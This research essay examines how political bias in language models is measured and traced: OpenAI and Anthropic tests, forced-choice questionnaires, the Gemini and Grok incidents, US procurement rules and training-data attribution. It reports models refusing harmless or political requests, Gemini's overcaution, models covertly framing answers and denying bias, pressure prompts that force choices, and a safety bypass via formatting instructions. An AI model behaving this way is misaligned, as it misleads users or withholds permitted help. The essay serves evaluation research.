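The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) examines how a model responds as the user's own slant changes. It has about 500 prompts, with five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal questions through neutral ones to emotionally charged conservative ones. A version of GPT-5 read each answer alone and scored it from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

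- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user had not asked for one side
- declining a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, which had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts affected the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. Biased answers usually presented an opinion as the model's own, covered viewpoints unevenly or amplified the user's stance, and refusals were rare.

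OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is small partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If, for example, 1% of responses were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's test and 39.3% for sentiment consistency. These results are compatible, because the graders looked for different things.

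| Score | What the grader reads | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency (Phan and colleagues) | Both answers in a pair | Differences in rhetoric |
| Helpfulness consistency (Phan and colleagues) | One answer | Refusing, hedging, moralising, lack of evidence |
| Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Both answers in a pair | Unequal depth, engagement or evidence |
| Bias score (OpenAI) | One answer | The five faults above |

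An assistant could write equally long and well-supported essays for both parties but say that one party "states" its figures and the other "claims" them. The essays would probably pass Anthropic's test but lose points for sentiment consistency. OpenAI's grader could easily miss the difference, because "claims" looks unremarkable in a single answer. An assistant that offered its own opinion on every subject, equally firmly for both sides, might do well on symmetry, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for expressing opinions.

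Checking more things can also make a grader more likely to find accidental differences. Anthropic points out that hardly any model would pass if even-handed answers had to put words like "although" in exactly the same place. If a grader checked 38 techniques separately, and each had a 3% chance of differing between two answers by accident, only 0.97³⁸, or 31%, of the pairs would show no difference. Phan and colleagues told their judge not to treat the list as a checklist, but a longer list still gives it more chances to find a difference.

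Phan and colleagues also disagree with the companies about caveats. Anthropic treats opposing perspectives as a sign of balance and reports that Opus 4.1 included them in 46% of answers. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge allows one brief caveat but takes points off for discussing opposing perspectives at length. So the same paragraph of counterarguments could improve a model's results on one test and worsen them on the other.

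The length of the answer can also determine the result. In 2026 the Washington Post tested chatbots on political questions and counted how often they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times more often than right-leaning ones. If that is right, a developer's stated politics do not necessarily determine which way its model leans.

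But the newspaper had limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two models and removed the test's restrictions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's original result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
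| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Also without the other style instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. For example, it removed a question about conquering territory for resources, on which most Republicans would probably agree with the supposedly left-leaning answer.

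Mentioning both sides did not make the answers neutral. Newer models rescored the answers for which side each answer favored or treated more seriously. By that measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least slightly, compared with 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. One person ran this test, mainly using language models as judges, and loaded wording in some questions may have affected the answers.

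### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues also tried to reduce the differences they had measured. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half the prompts asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and they rewarded direct, well-supported answers.

The other half of the prompts were just "Tell me about" followed by a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers that appeared neutral, one with a hidden left-wing slant and the other with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge then placed the trained model's answer on a scale between the two samples and also scored its substance. The reward was the product of the two results, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training.

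| Answer | Points for balance | Points for substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, with an empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, with no evaluation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A somewhat slanted answer that reaches a real conclusion therefore earns more than a balanced one that avoids any judgement.

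After training, Qwen3-14B scored higher than every leading model tested. The table compares this result with a simpler correction, in which Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
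| Claude Opus 4.7 without instructions | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The instructions improved Claude's symmetry but reduced its helpfulness score by almost the same amount. Part of the trade-off arises because Anthropic instructs the model to end a persuasive text with opposing perspectives, while the helpfulness judge penalises answers that discuss them at length. Many users might not consider such an answer less helpful.

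Qwen's improvement is impressive for so few training prompts, but the test resembled the training, with the same list of techniques and similar definitions of a helpful answer. Anthropic's test uses quite different prompts, so Qwen's result on it is useful independent evidence. Even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% on that test, and refusals fell from 4% to none. Phan and colleagues have not shown that the method works equally well on a much larger model.

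Training also changed behaviour it had not directly targeted. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between American policy proposals before and after training, and its position moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. A developer who used this training only to make the model's wording more even would therefore also have changed which policies it favours.

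### The midpoint defines neutrality

This kind of training teaches a model that neutral means halfway between the two anchors. Suppose slant runs from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). If the left anchor is at −6 and the right anchor is at +6, the midpoint is 0. But if the model that writes the anchors produces only a weak right-wing version, at +2, the midpoint moves to −2. The trained model would then learn a mild left tilt, because that tilt gets the highest reward.

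Phan and colleagues recognise this risk, and they checked four models before choosing one to write the anchors. In 55.4% of GPT-5.5's pairs, the two anchors were nearly or completely indistinguishable, while 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were clear enough to use. The check established that the anchors differed and leaned in the intended directions, but not that they were equally far from the centre. Readers with varied politics could test that by scoring the anchors without knowing how the model had produced them.

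Even perfectly placed anchors involve a political choice. The midpoint between American liberals and conservatives on public healthcare would seem right-wing in many countries where conservatives also support public healthcare. The midpoint can also move when a party changes its policy, even if the evidence has not changed, as the LessWrong post notes about Republicans and tariffs. And if one side is wrong about a fact, the halfway position is partly wrong too. Phan and colleagues say that their method targets only contested differences and leaves consensus positions alone, but somebody has to decide what counts as contested.

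As an alternative, they suggest a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people deliberate and recommend policies. Its conclusions might be closer than a midpoint to what the public would accept. But this would replace one definition of neutrality with another, and the public's view can also be mistaken.

Each company's test relies on its own definition of bias. OpenAI's grader checks answers against the company's written standards for objectivity, and even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate those standards did not receive a perfect score. The real conclusions that Phan and colleagues reward could count as personal opinions under OpenAI's rules. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

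### Effects on users

Slanted answers can change people's political choices, at least in experiments. University of Washington researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with help from ChatGPT. Each person used either an unmodified version, one with a liberal bias or one with a conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its bias than people who used the unmodified version, even if they didn't already agree with the chatbot.

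The researchers had made two of the chatbots biased on purpose, so the experiment does not show how much a small accidental bias would matter. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with 935 voters, is closer to ordinary use. According to Phan and colleagues' summary, brief conversations with language models reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. A shift in what people say just after a conversation may fade before they vote. The models could also have persuaded people with sound arguments, so a change of opinion does not by itself prove that the answers were slanted.

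Neither experiment isolated the small differences in wording that make up a framing tilt. To do that, researchers could show half their participants the plain paragraph about the Northern Farmers' Union and the other half the same facts arranged like the paragraph about the Southern Farmers' Union. Both versions would use the same union name, and researchers would then ask participants how much they trust the union. Refusals would need a different experiment, because a user whose request is refused has no answer to react to. That user might give up, ask a different assistant or find a less careful source, and the effect on their views would depend on which they did.

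## Why unintended slant looks deliberate in output audits

An output audit compares only an assistant's answers, and ordinary training can produce answers very similar to those a deliberate plan would produce. An auditor who finds that an assistant consistently treats one side more gently may ask who decided that, because a consistent slant in a person usually comes from an opinion or a plan.

### Five signs and their ordinary causes

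Auditors and critics tend to treat five features of a slant as signs of intent:

- It goes in one direction across many subjects.
- It persists when the auditor rewords the questions or tests a newer version.
- Models from competing companies share it.
- Each answer is defensible on its own.
- The model denies being biased.

An assistant's answers can slant in one direction across many topics because they share causes. The same weights produce all of them, and often a single reward model scored them in training, so one preference, such as one for a constructive tone, can slant answers on many topics. If an audit finds fifty pairs of answers that slant the same way, they may all have one cause, so they are not fifty independent pieces of evidence of intent. For example, the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained only on facts mostly leaned left, though nobody chose that.

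A slant can also persist without anyone intending it. Rewording a question does not change the model's weights, so a learned habit usually survives. A habit can also carry over to the next model when developers reuse old outputs as training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. If a developer keeps releasing models with a tilt it has already measured, that is evidence that it accepts the tilt, but not that it planned it.

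Agreement between different companies' models may look like coordination. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the more capable models had more similar preferences. On 150 proposals for American policy, models from different companies clustered together, in line with earlier reports of a left lean. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training text is the reason but did not test this. Companies may also use the same public preference data, recruit raters from similar groups, or train on answers written by each other's models. Agreement can therefore arise without a common intention, though it does not rule one out, because employees at different companies may also share political views.

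Phan and colleagues call the rhetorical techniques on their list "individually defensible" and argue that the bias is detectable only in aggregate. Preference training can produce this pattern, just as a careful propagandist would. Raters can reject an answer that is rude, false or plainly partisan, but they compare only answers to the same prompt. Rating therefore tends to remove slants visible in a single answer and leave those visible only across answers to different prompts.

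A denial of bias can seem like an attempt to hide something. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied different values for lives in different countries, and they note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. But models learn to give denials, just as they learn to give other answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 replies in which models had not picked an option on a political questionnaire. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, typically with a phrase like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". An assistant also has no record of its answers to thousands of other users, so it cannot check whether they are even-handed. It would probably deny bias whether its slant was planned, accidental or nonexistent.

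### How much a consistent slant shows

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much the discovery of a slant should change an auditor's mind. Suppose that before seeing any answers, the auditor puts the odds of design at 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. Design here means that a person planned the slant or that the model pursues it as a goal. After finding a consistent slant, the auditor should update the odds as follows:

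new odds = old odds × P(consistent slant | design) / P(consistent slant | accident)

A planned slant would almost always be consistent, so assume the probability of seeing a consistent slant is 0.95 if it was planned. Accidental causes, such as a lean shared by raters, also tend to push in one direction, so assume the probability is 0.8 if it was not. Odds of 1/9 that the slant was planned then become 1/9 × 0.95/0.8 = 0.132, which raises the probability from 10% to about 12%. The auditor has learned that the slant exists but very little about its cause.

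An auditor who assumes that accidents are random will reach a different conclusion, because random errors would rarely all lean in the same direction. This auditor might set the second probability at 0.05.

| P(consistent slant by accident) | Ratio of the two probabilities | Probability of design before | Probability of design after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 10% | 68% |

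The error grows if the auditor repeats it. Suppose the auditor finds a second sign, such as persistence, and treats it as independent of the first, with the same probabilities. The probability of design would rise to about 14% using 0.8, but to about 98% using 0.05. The signs are not actually independent, because a habit stored in the weights will tend to be both consistent and persistent, so the second sign should add even less.

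All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often accidental slants are consistent. The result also depends on the starting odds. An auditor who began at 50% would end at about 54% using 0.8. This change is also small, but an auditor who already strongly suspected a developer would still do so.

Significance tests make it easy to confuse unintended slant with random variation. If an assistant favoured one side or the other at random on each of six topics, all six would lean the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). A researcher who finds six out of six can reasonably reject chance and conclude that the slant is probably real. But biased preference data can produce a consistent slant without anyone intending it, and the test cannot distinguish this from a deliberate plan.

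A finding that matched a more specific prediction would be better evidence. Suppose the auditor suspected in advance that a developer wanted a left slant, and accidental slants were equally likely to go either way. Accidents would then produce a consistent left slant with probability 0.4, and finding one would raise the probability that the slant was deliberate to about 21%. If the training text already leaned left, accidental slants would go left more often, and the increase would be smaller.

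Phan and colleagues report that leading models' answers to political questions are often indistinguishable from those of a model told to appear neutral while covertly pushing partisan beliefs. If a planned slant and an accidental one are equally likely to produce such answers, the answers are not evidence of covert intent. An auditor who put the chance of intent at 10% before seeing them should keep it at 10%.

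### Tests that force a choice

Some tests also make a model's slant look firmer than it is. Röttger and colleagues studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that had given this test to language models, and ten of those had instructed the models to pick an option.

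Röttger and colleagues first left out that instruction. Five of their ten models almost never picked an option, and even the most compliant one did so for only 76% of the statements. In the 100 replies the researchers examined, the models argued both sides 63 times and one side 22 times. The researchers then applied increasing pressure, including a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under this pressure, the GPT-3.5 models picked an option for at least 81% of the statements, while the GPT-4 models still rarely did. A choice that a model makes only under pressure is poor evidence of what it does in ordinary use.

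The wording of the question also affected how strongly the models leaned. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to state its opinion instead of asking how it perceived each statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. (Negative scores are left-wing on the economic scale and libertarian on the social scale.) That shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. But the two models tested this way stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings.

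The same two models gave different answers again when the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post. On about a third of the statements, they switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing, and never the reverse. At least two-thirds of the changes on economic questions were towards the right. The one-way change looks like a general tendency to object in free text, which would move a model's score left or right depending on how the statements were worded. The researchers still told the models to take a clear stance, so they did not test what the models would write if they could give a balanced answer.

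*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the test's fixed options cannot capture open-ended reasoning, but defends using it by citing a 2024 study by David Rozado, in which models leaned in a consistent direction across different questionnaires. That consistency makes the lean less likely to be a quirk of one set of questions. However, questionnaires that all lack a neutral option could still share the same flaw, and a lean that appears in every test can still be unintended.

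### Balanced answers in Llama 3.1 8B

Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may result from forced choice. She compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B using 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. She also measured each version's internal state along a direction that separated tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic members. Higher numbers were closer to the Republican tweets.

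The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, while the post-trained model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07. Tam describes the post-trained model's answers as consistently neutral, with several perspectives on contested issues. When she pushed each model's internal state towards particular partisan themes, the base model's text became partisan but the post-trained model's text stayed balanced. She concludes that post-training left the model's partisan knowledge in place but disconnected it from what the model writes.

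Nearly all the post-trained model's scores were on the Republican side, with an average of 0.169. An auditor who saw only those scores might have reported a right-wing bias. But about two-thirds of the average was a constant that came from the congressional tweets Tam had used to analyse the scores. The largest remaining contribution came from a feature associated with numbered lists, cited statistics and formal language. Republicans apparently used this style more in the tweets. The model therefore seemed slightly Republican partly because post-training had taught it to write formal, structured answers.

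Tam's study covers one small model from 2024. She found the partisan direction in the post-trained version, so we cannot read the base model's scores as party leanings. She does not explain how she scored answers as balanced, so some may still have been slanted in their framing. She also did not give the model a forced-choice test. Her explanation of the left lean is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same model both forced-choice and free-text tests, with a stated method for scoring the free text.

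### Whether coherent choices reveal values

A slant could be goal-directed without anyone planning it if the model itself had values and acted on them. Mazeika and colleagues argue that current models have values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results.

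To see whether the choices fitted together, they gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

As in the classifier example, Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models also preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-valued option over 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

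Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this hierarchy depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. The model again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that required a preference. It chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons on a five-point scale that included that option. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers largely result from how researchers ask the question.

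Their result is striking but does not settle the matter. "No preference" is the obviously acceptable answer to a question about whose lives matter more, and post-training could have taught GPT-4o to give it without removing an inclination that affects less obvious cases. The original test also left some room for neutrality, because a model that always picked the first option would score 50% once the researchers combined both orders. Khan and colleagues tested only one model in this experiment and averaged its ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. They do not claim that tests of this kind are fundamentally invalid.

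On the other hand, a leaning that appears only when a model isn't allowed to stay neutral may never affect its ordinary answers. The dispute therefore depends on whether forced choices predict what models do elsewhere, and two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that they do.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose an outcome at least as often when its attractive feature is made stronger. GPT-5.4 passed this test in only 41.3% of the series with reasoning turned off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions (54.1% and 74.3%), so coherence did not simply increase with size. The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as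 a failure.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models. They then asked the models to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations) and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

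The models could change the quality of their work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to do well, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons with ordinary ones. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no such consequence. So direct instructions and harmful causes affected a model's writing, but its ranking of outcomes did not act as an incentive.

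But framing may be more like giving advice than like working harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and their refusals. Phan and colleagues also found a link between wording and forced choices. Before their consistency training, Qwen3-14B's choices gave a lower value to the lives of every non-white racial group than to those of white people. The training brought these values much closer together without targeting them, so forced choices may share causes with ordinary answers.

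Even shared causes would not make the slant a goal. A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, so its preferences among those answers can never be circular. They are coherent in this sense, but the reward model has no plan to change anyone's mind. To show that a model pursues a slant as a goal, researchers would need evidence that it adjusts its behaviour to bring about a result, such as changing tactics when a user is not convinced.

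### "Manipulation" as a description of behaviour

Phan and colleagues write that models "covertly manipulate user opinion", but their evidence consists of patterns in the models' answers. They define bias as inconsistency. In their example, someone who says "I hate cats" is not necessarily biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. An auditor can apply this definition without knowing what caused the inconsistency. "Covertly" can mean only that a reader would struggle to notice the bias in a single response.

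There is a case for using a word as strong as "manipulation". If a user comes away with a lower opinion of the southern union, the effect is the same whether or not anyone planned it, and a developer could otherwise excuse any slant by saying that nobody meant it. But in everyday use the word implies an aim, so readers who see it in a headline will probably assume that the company or the model was trying to influence them. That assumption can also misdirect the remedy, because a company that looks for a culprit may overlook its preference data.

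Tam's title, *The Neutral Mask*, has a similar problem, since a mask suggests someone hiding behind it. The partisan structure she found may just be knowledge the model needs. An assistant could not accurately describe what the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, stands for unless it represented political differences. Röttger and colleagues avoided these implications by writing about opinions "manifested in" language models instead of opinions that models have. Authors who use "manipulation" can prevent most of the confusion by stating whether they mean a pattern, an effect on readers or an intention, since each requires different evidence.

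### Gemini's pictures and Grok's instructions

Two well-known incidents show how misleading the five signs can be. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. President Trump later cited an unnamed model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in his executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He blamed training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy.

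In a blog post that month, Google agreed that it had deliberately tuned the feature to show a range of people, but said it had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It added that the model had become much more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

Google therefore intended the rule, but says it did not intend the rule's effect on pictures of Vikings. The pictures are consistent with this account, since an obviously inaccurate Viking is more likely to embarrass a company than to persuade anybody, but they do not prove it. An auditor could see that the model consistently added variety, but not whether Google had considered historical requests and accepted the errors.

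In the other incident, somebody did intervene. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the assistant that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or explain the motive, so it is not known whether they aimed to change users' beliefs. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

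Grok's replies had a consistent direction but lacked the other four signs. They lasted for hours instead of persisting across versions, and other companies' assistants did not share them. A reply about South Africa to an unrelated post is hard to defend even on its own. According to press reports, some replies stated that Grok's creators had instructed it to accept the claims, which is the opposite of a denial. An auditor who relied on the five signs would have been more suspicious of an ordinary accidental tilt than of this deliberate change. A more careful intervention might have shown more of the signs.

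A better clue was that Grok's behaviour changed suddenly on a single topic. Suppose such a change has a probability of 0.5 if the slant is deliberate and 0.02 if it is accidental. Odds of 1 to 9 that it is deliberate would then rise to 25 to 9, a probability of about 74%. These numbers are again invented. An auditor would need to check whether the company had just released a new model, since mentions of goblins also jumped after a release. Even in Grok's case, the public learned the cause from xAI's account of the changed instructions, not from the replies alone.

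### How American neutrality rules treat intent

Trump's July 2025 order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must comply with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle requires models to be neutral tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

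An accidental tilt would not break the rule for developers, because nobody encoded it intentionally. It might break the rule for models, because the order does not define "manipulate" and the word could include unintended behaviour. The exception also allows some deliberate slants, such as a developer instructing a model to argue from a conservative or progressive viewpoint, as long as users can readily find out about the instruction.

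Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that White House adviser David Sacks told reporters at the order's release that the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, would prepare the contract language. In December, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). He kept the wording about intentional encoding but dropped "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. He did not explain how an agency should establish intent.

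The guidance relies mostly on documents and outputs. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For some uses, an agency may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practical, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

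These requests would help identify some causes of slant more than others. A system prompt could reveal an instruction like the one somebody gave Grok, and paired prompts could reveal a consistent difference in treatment. The list does not specifically mention preference data, the people who rated answers or the reward model, although the summary documents may describe some of these. An agency could therefore confirm a tilt without learning its cause.

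An agency may not need to know whether a slant was intended. Vought told agencies to write contracts that they can terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor would then pay for removing the model. A vendor that refuses to correct a known slant has at least decided to keep it, whatever caused it, and that decision is much easier to establish than intent during training.

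Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to add the new terms to those contracts only where practicable. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order and the guidance appear to remain in force as of October 2026, with an exception for national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the guidance to those too. The guidance will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the director of the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

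## What evidence from training can show about the cause

An assistant's answers alone rarely show why it is slanted, but its developer may have kept other evidence, such as the reward models, the preference data, the instructions to raters, and saved copies of the assistant from each stage of training.

Suppose the northern farmers' union wants to keep milk quotas and the southern union wants to abolish them. Users ask an assistant for the best argument on each side. Over many matched requests, it adds an average of one caveat to arguments for keeping quotas and three to arguments for abolishing them. The table shows what a developer would expect to find under each of three explanations for this gap.

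| Test | Accident in the preference data | Inherited from the base model | Chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score matched answers | Caveats earn more on the abolition side | Caveats earn the same on both sides | Caveats earn more on the abolition side, if the person changed a reward |
| Compare saved copies | Gap appears in preference training | Gap exists from the start | Gap appears at the stage the person changed |
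| Remove suspect data and retrain | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap shrinks, if the person changed those data |
| Read rules and rater instructions | No rule favours a side | No rule favours a side | A rule or instruction favours a side |

Every test except reading the rules and instructions can give the same result for a deliberate change as for an accident. Those tests can locate the cause of a slant without showing whether anyone intended it.

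### Scoring matched answers

The developer writes each quota argument in two versions, one plain and one with an added caveat. It scores both with every reward signal used in training, including any safety reward model or AI judge. It calculates how much more a caveat adds to the score on the abolition side than on the other side, as in the earlier comparison of caveats about the two unions.

Even a small difference in reward can matter, because optimisation can enlarge its effect. If a caveat adds 0.1 points to the reward for an abolition argument and nothing to the reward for an opposing one, training with β = 0.1 would raise the share of abolition arguments with a caveat from 50% to 73%.

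For an assistant trained with DPO, the developer can calculate the reward that the training implied. For an answer y to a prompt x, it is

β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels out in the comparison. This is weaker evidence because it comes from the assistant's own probabilities before and after DPO. It can confirm that DPO made caveats more common on one side, but not which feature of the data was responsible.

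A result of zero doesn't rule out the reward signals as the cause. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread to prompts where the company had never applied the reward, and a habit of adding caveats could likewise spread from another subject to quota arguments. A positive result doesn't prove that raters caused the preference, because the reward model may have inherited it from its own base model.

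### Comparing saved copies

To find out when the gap appeared, the developer gives the same matched requests to the base model and to the copy saved after each later training stage. It should also test the finished assistant with and without its system prompt. If the gap appears only with the prompt, the cause is probably an instruction rather than training.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used saved copies of a model from different stages of training to trace a preference unrelated to politics. In each test prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether to request a harmless or a harmful task, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral model should assign equal probability to heads and tails, but many assistants gave a higher probability to the side that led to the harmless task. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, an open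 model from the Allen Institute for AI, this preference was near zero in the base model and after training on example answers, then jumped at the DPO stage.

A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, had the same kinds of training but did not acquire the preference. Its DPO data compared a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's, while the Instruct data compared chat answers. The content of the comparisons therefore seems to matter more than the use of DPO, although this is only one pair of models.

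Political stances can appear before a model is trained on example answers or preference data. Ceron and colleagues found that most of the base models they studied already had stances resembling those in their training data. In the data for OLMo 3 7B, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training data, 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. The ratio was highest in the example answers, but fewer than 3% of them took a political side at all, so the ratio alone is not enough to show that they caused a slant.

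Several training stages can also contribute. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) used a different measure of bias on the same OLMo model. The proportion counted as biased was about 18% after pre-training, 36% after training on example answers, 46% after DPO and 52% after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

Comparisons with a base model need care because base models don't reliably answer requests. A scale built from the post-trained version, like Tam's partisan scale, may also not measure the same thing in the base model. An earlier stage of training than the one where a gap first appears may determine which side the gap favours. For example, a base model might be trained on many sceptical articles about abolishing quotas, but hedge only after preference training rewards a cautious style. The gap would first appear in preference training even if the preference data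 treated both sides alike.

### Removing a suspected cause and retraining

Retraining can provide stronger evidence because the developer changes one thing and observes the effect. In the quota example, the developer could remove the comparisons in which a hedged argument for abolition won, then repeat preference training from the copy of the model saved just before that stage. A separate control run should remove the same number of comparisons at random. If the gap shrinks only in the first run, the comparisons removed there probably contributed to it.

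Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used training data to trace an accidental fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model usually refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit. It almost never did this before direct preference optimization (DPO). The preference data contained 378,341 comparisons of answers from 20 language models, which GPT-4o had graded using a rubric. In some comparisons, the answer labelled as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

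Xiao and Aranguri searched for the comparisons responsible by calculating the difference between the model's internal states for the chosen and rejected answers. They ranked the comparisons by how closely this difference matched the direction of the unwanted change in behaviour. Retraining without 30,000 high-ranking comparisons reduced harmful answers by 63%, while keeping those comparisons but swapping their labels reduced harmful answers by 78%.

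A similar approach can work for refusals. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) summarised a small Llama model's refusal behaviour as explicit rules and measured how 200 training pairs affected those rules. When they retrained the model without pairs that mainly affected something unintended, accuracy was up to 4.5 percentage points higher than with the full set.

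Finding the right data to remove is often harder than retraining. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small model for answering one invented word with another, then tested methods for finding the training examples that taught it this habit. In two of three runs, ranking training steps only by the size of their update worked at least as well as the best method designed to look for the habit. Results for individual answers changed between training runs, and sometimes when the same model generated new answers.

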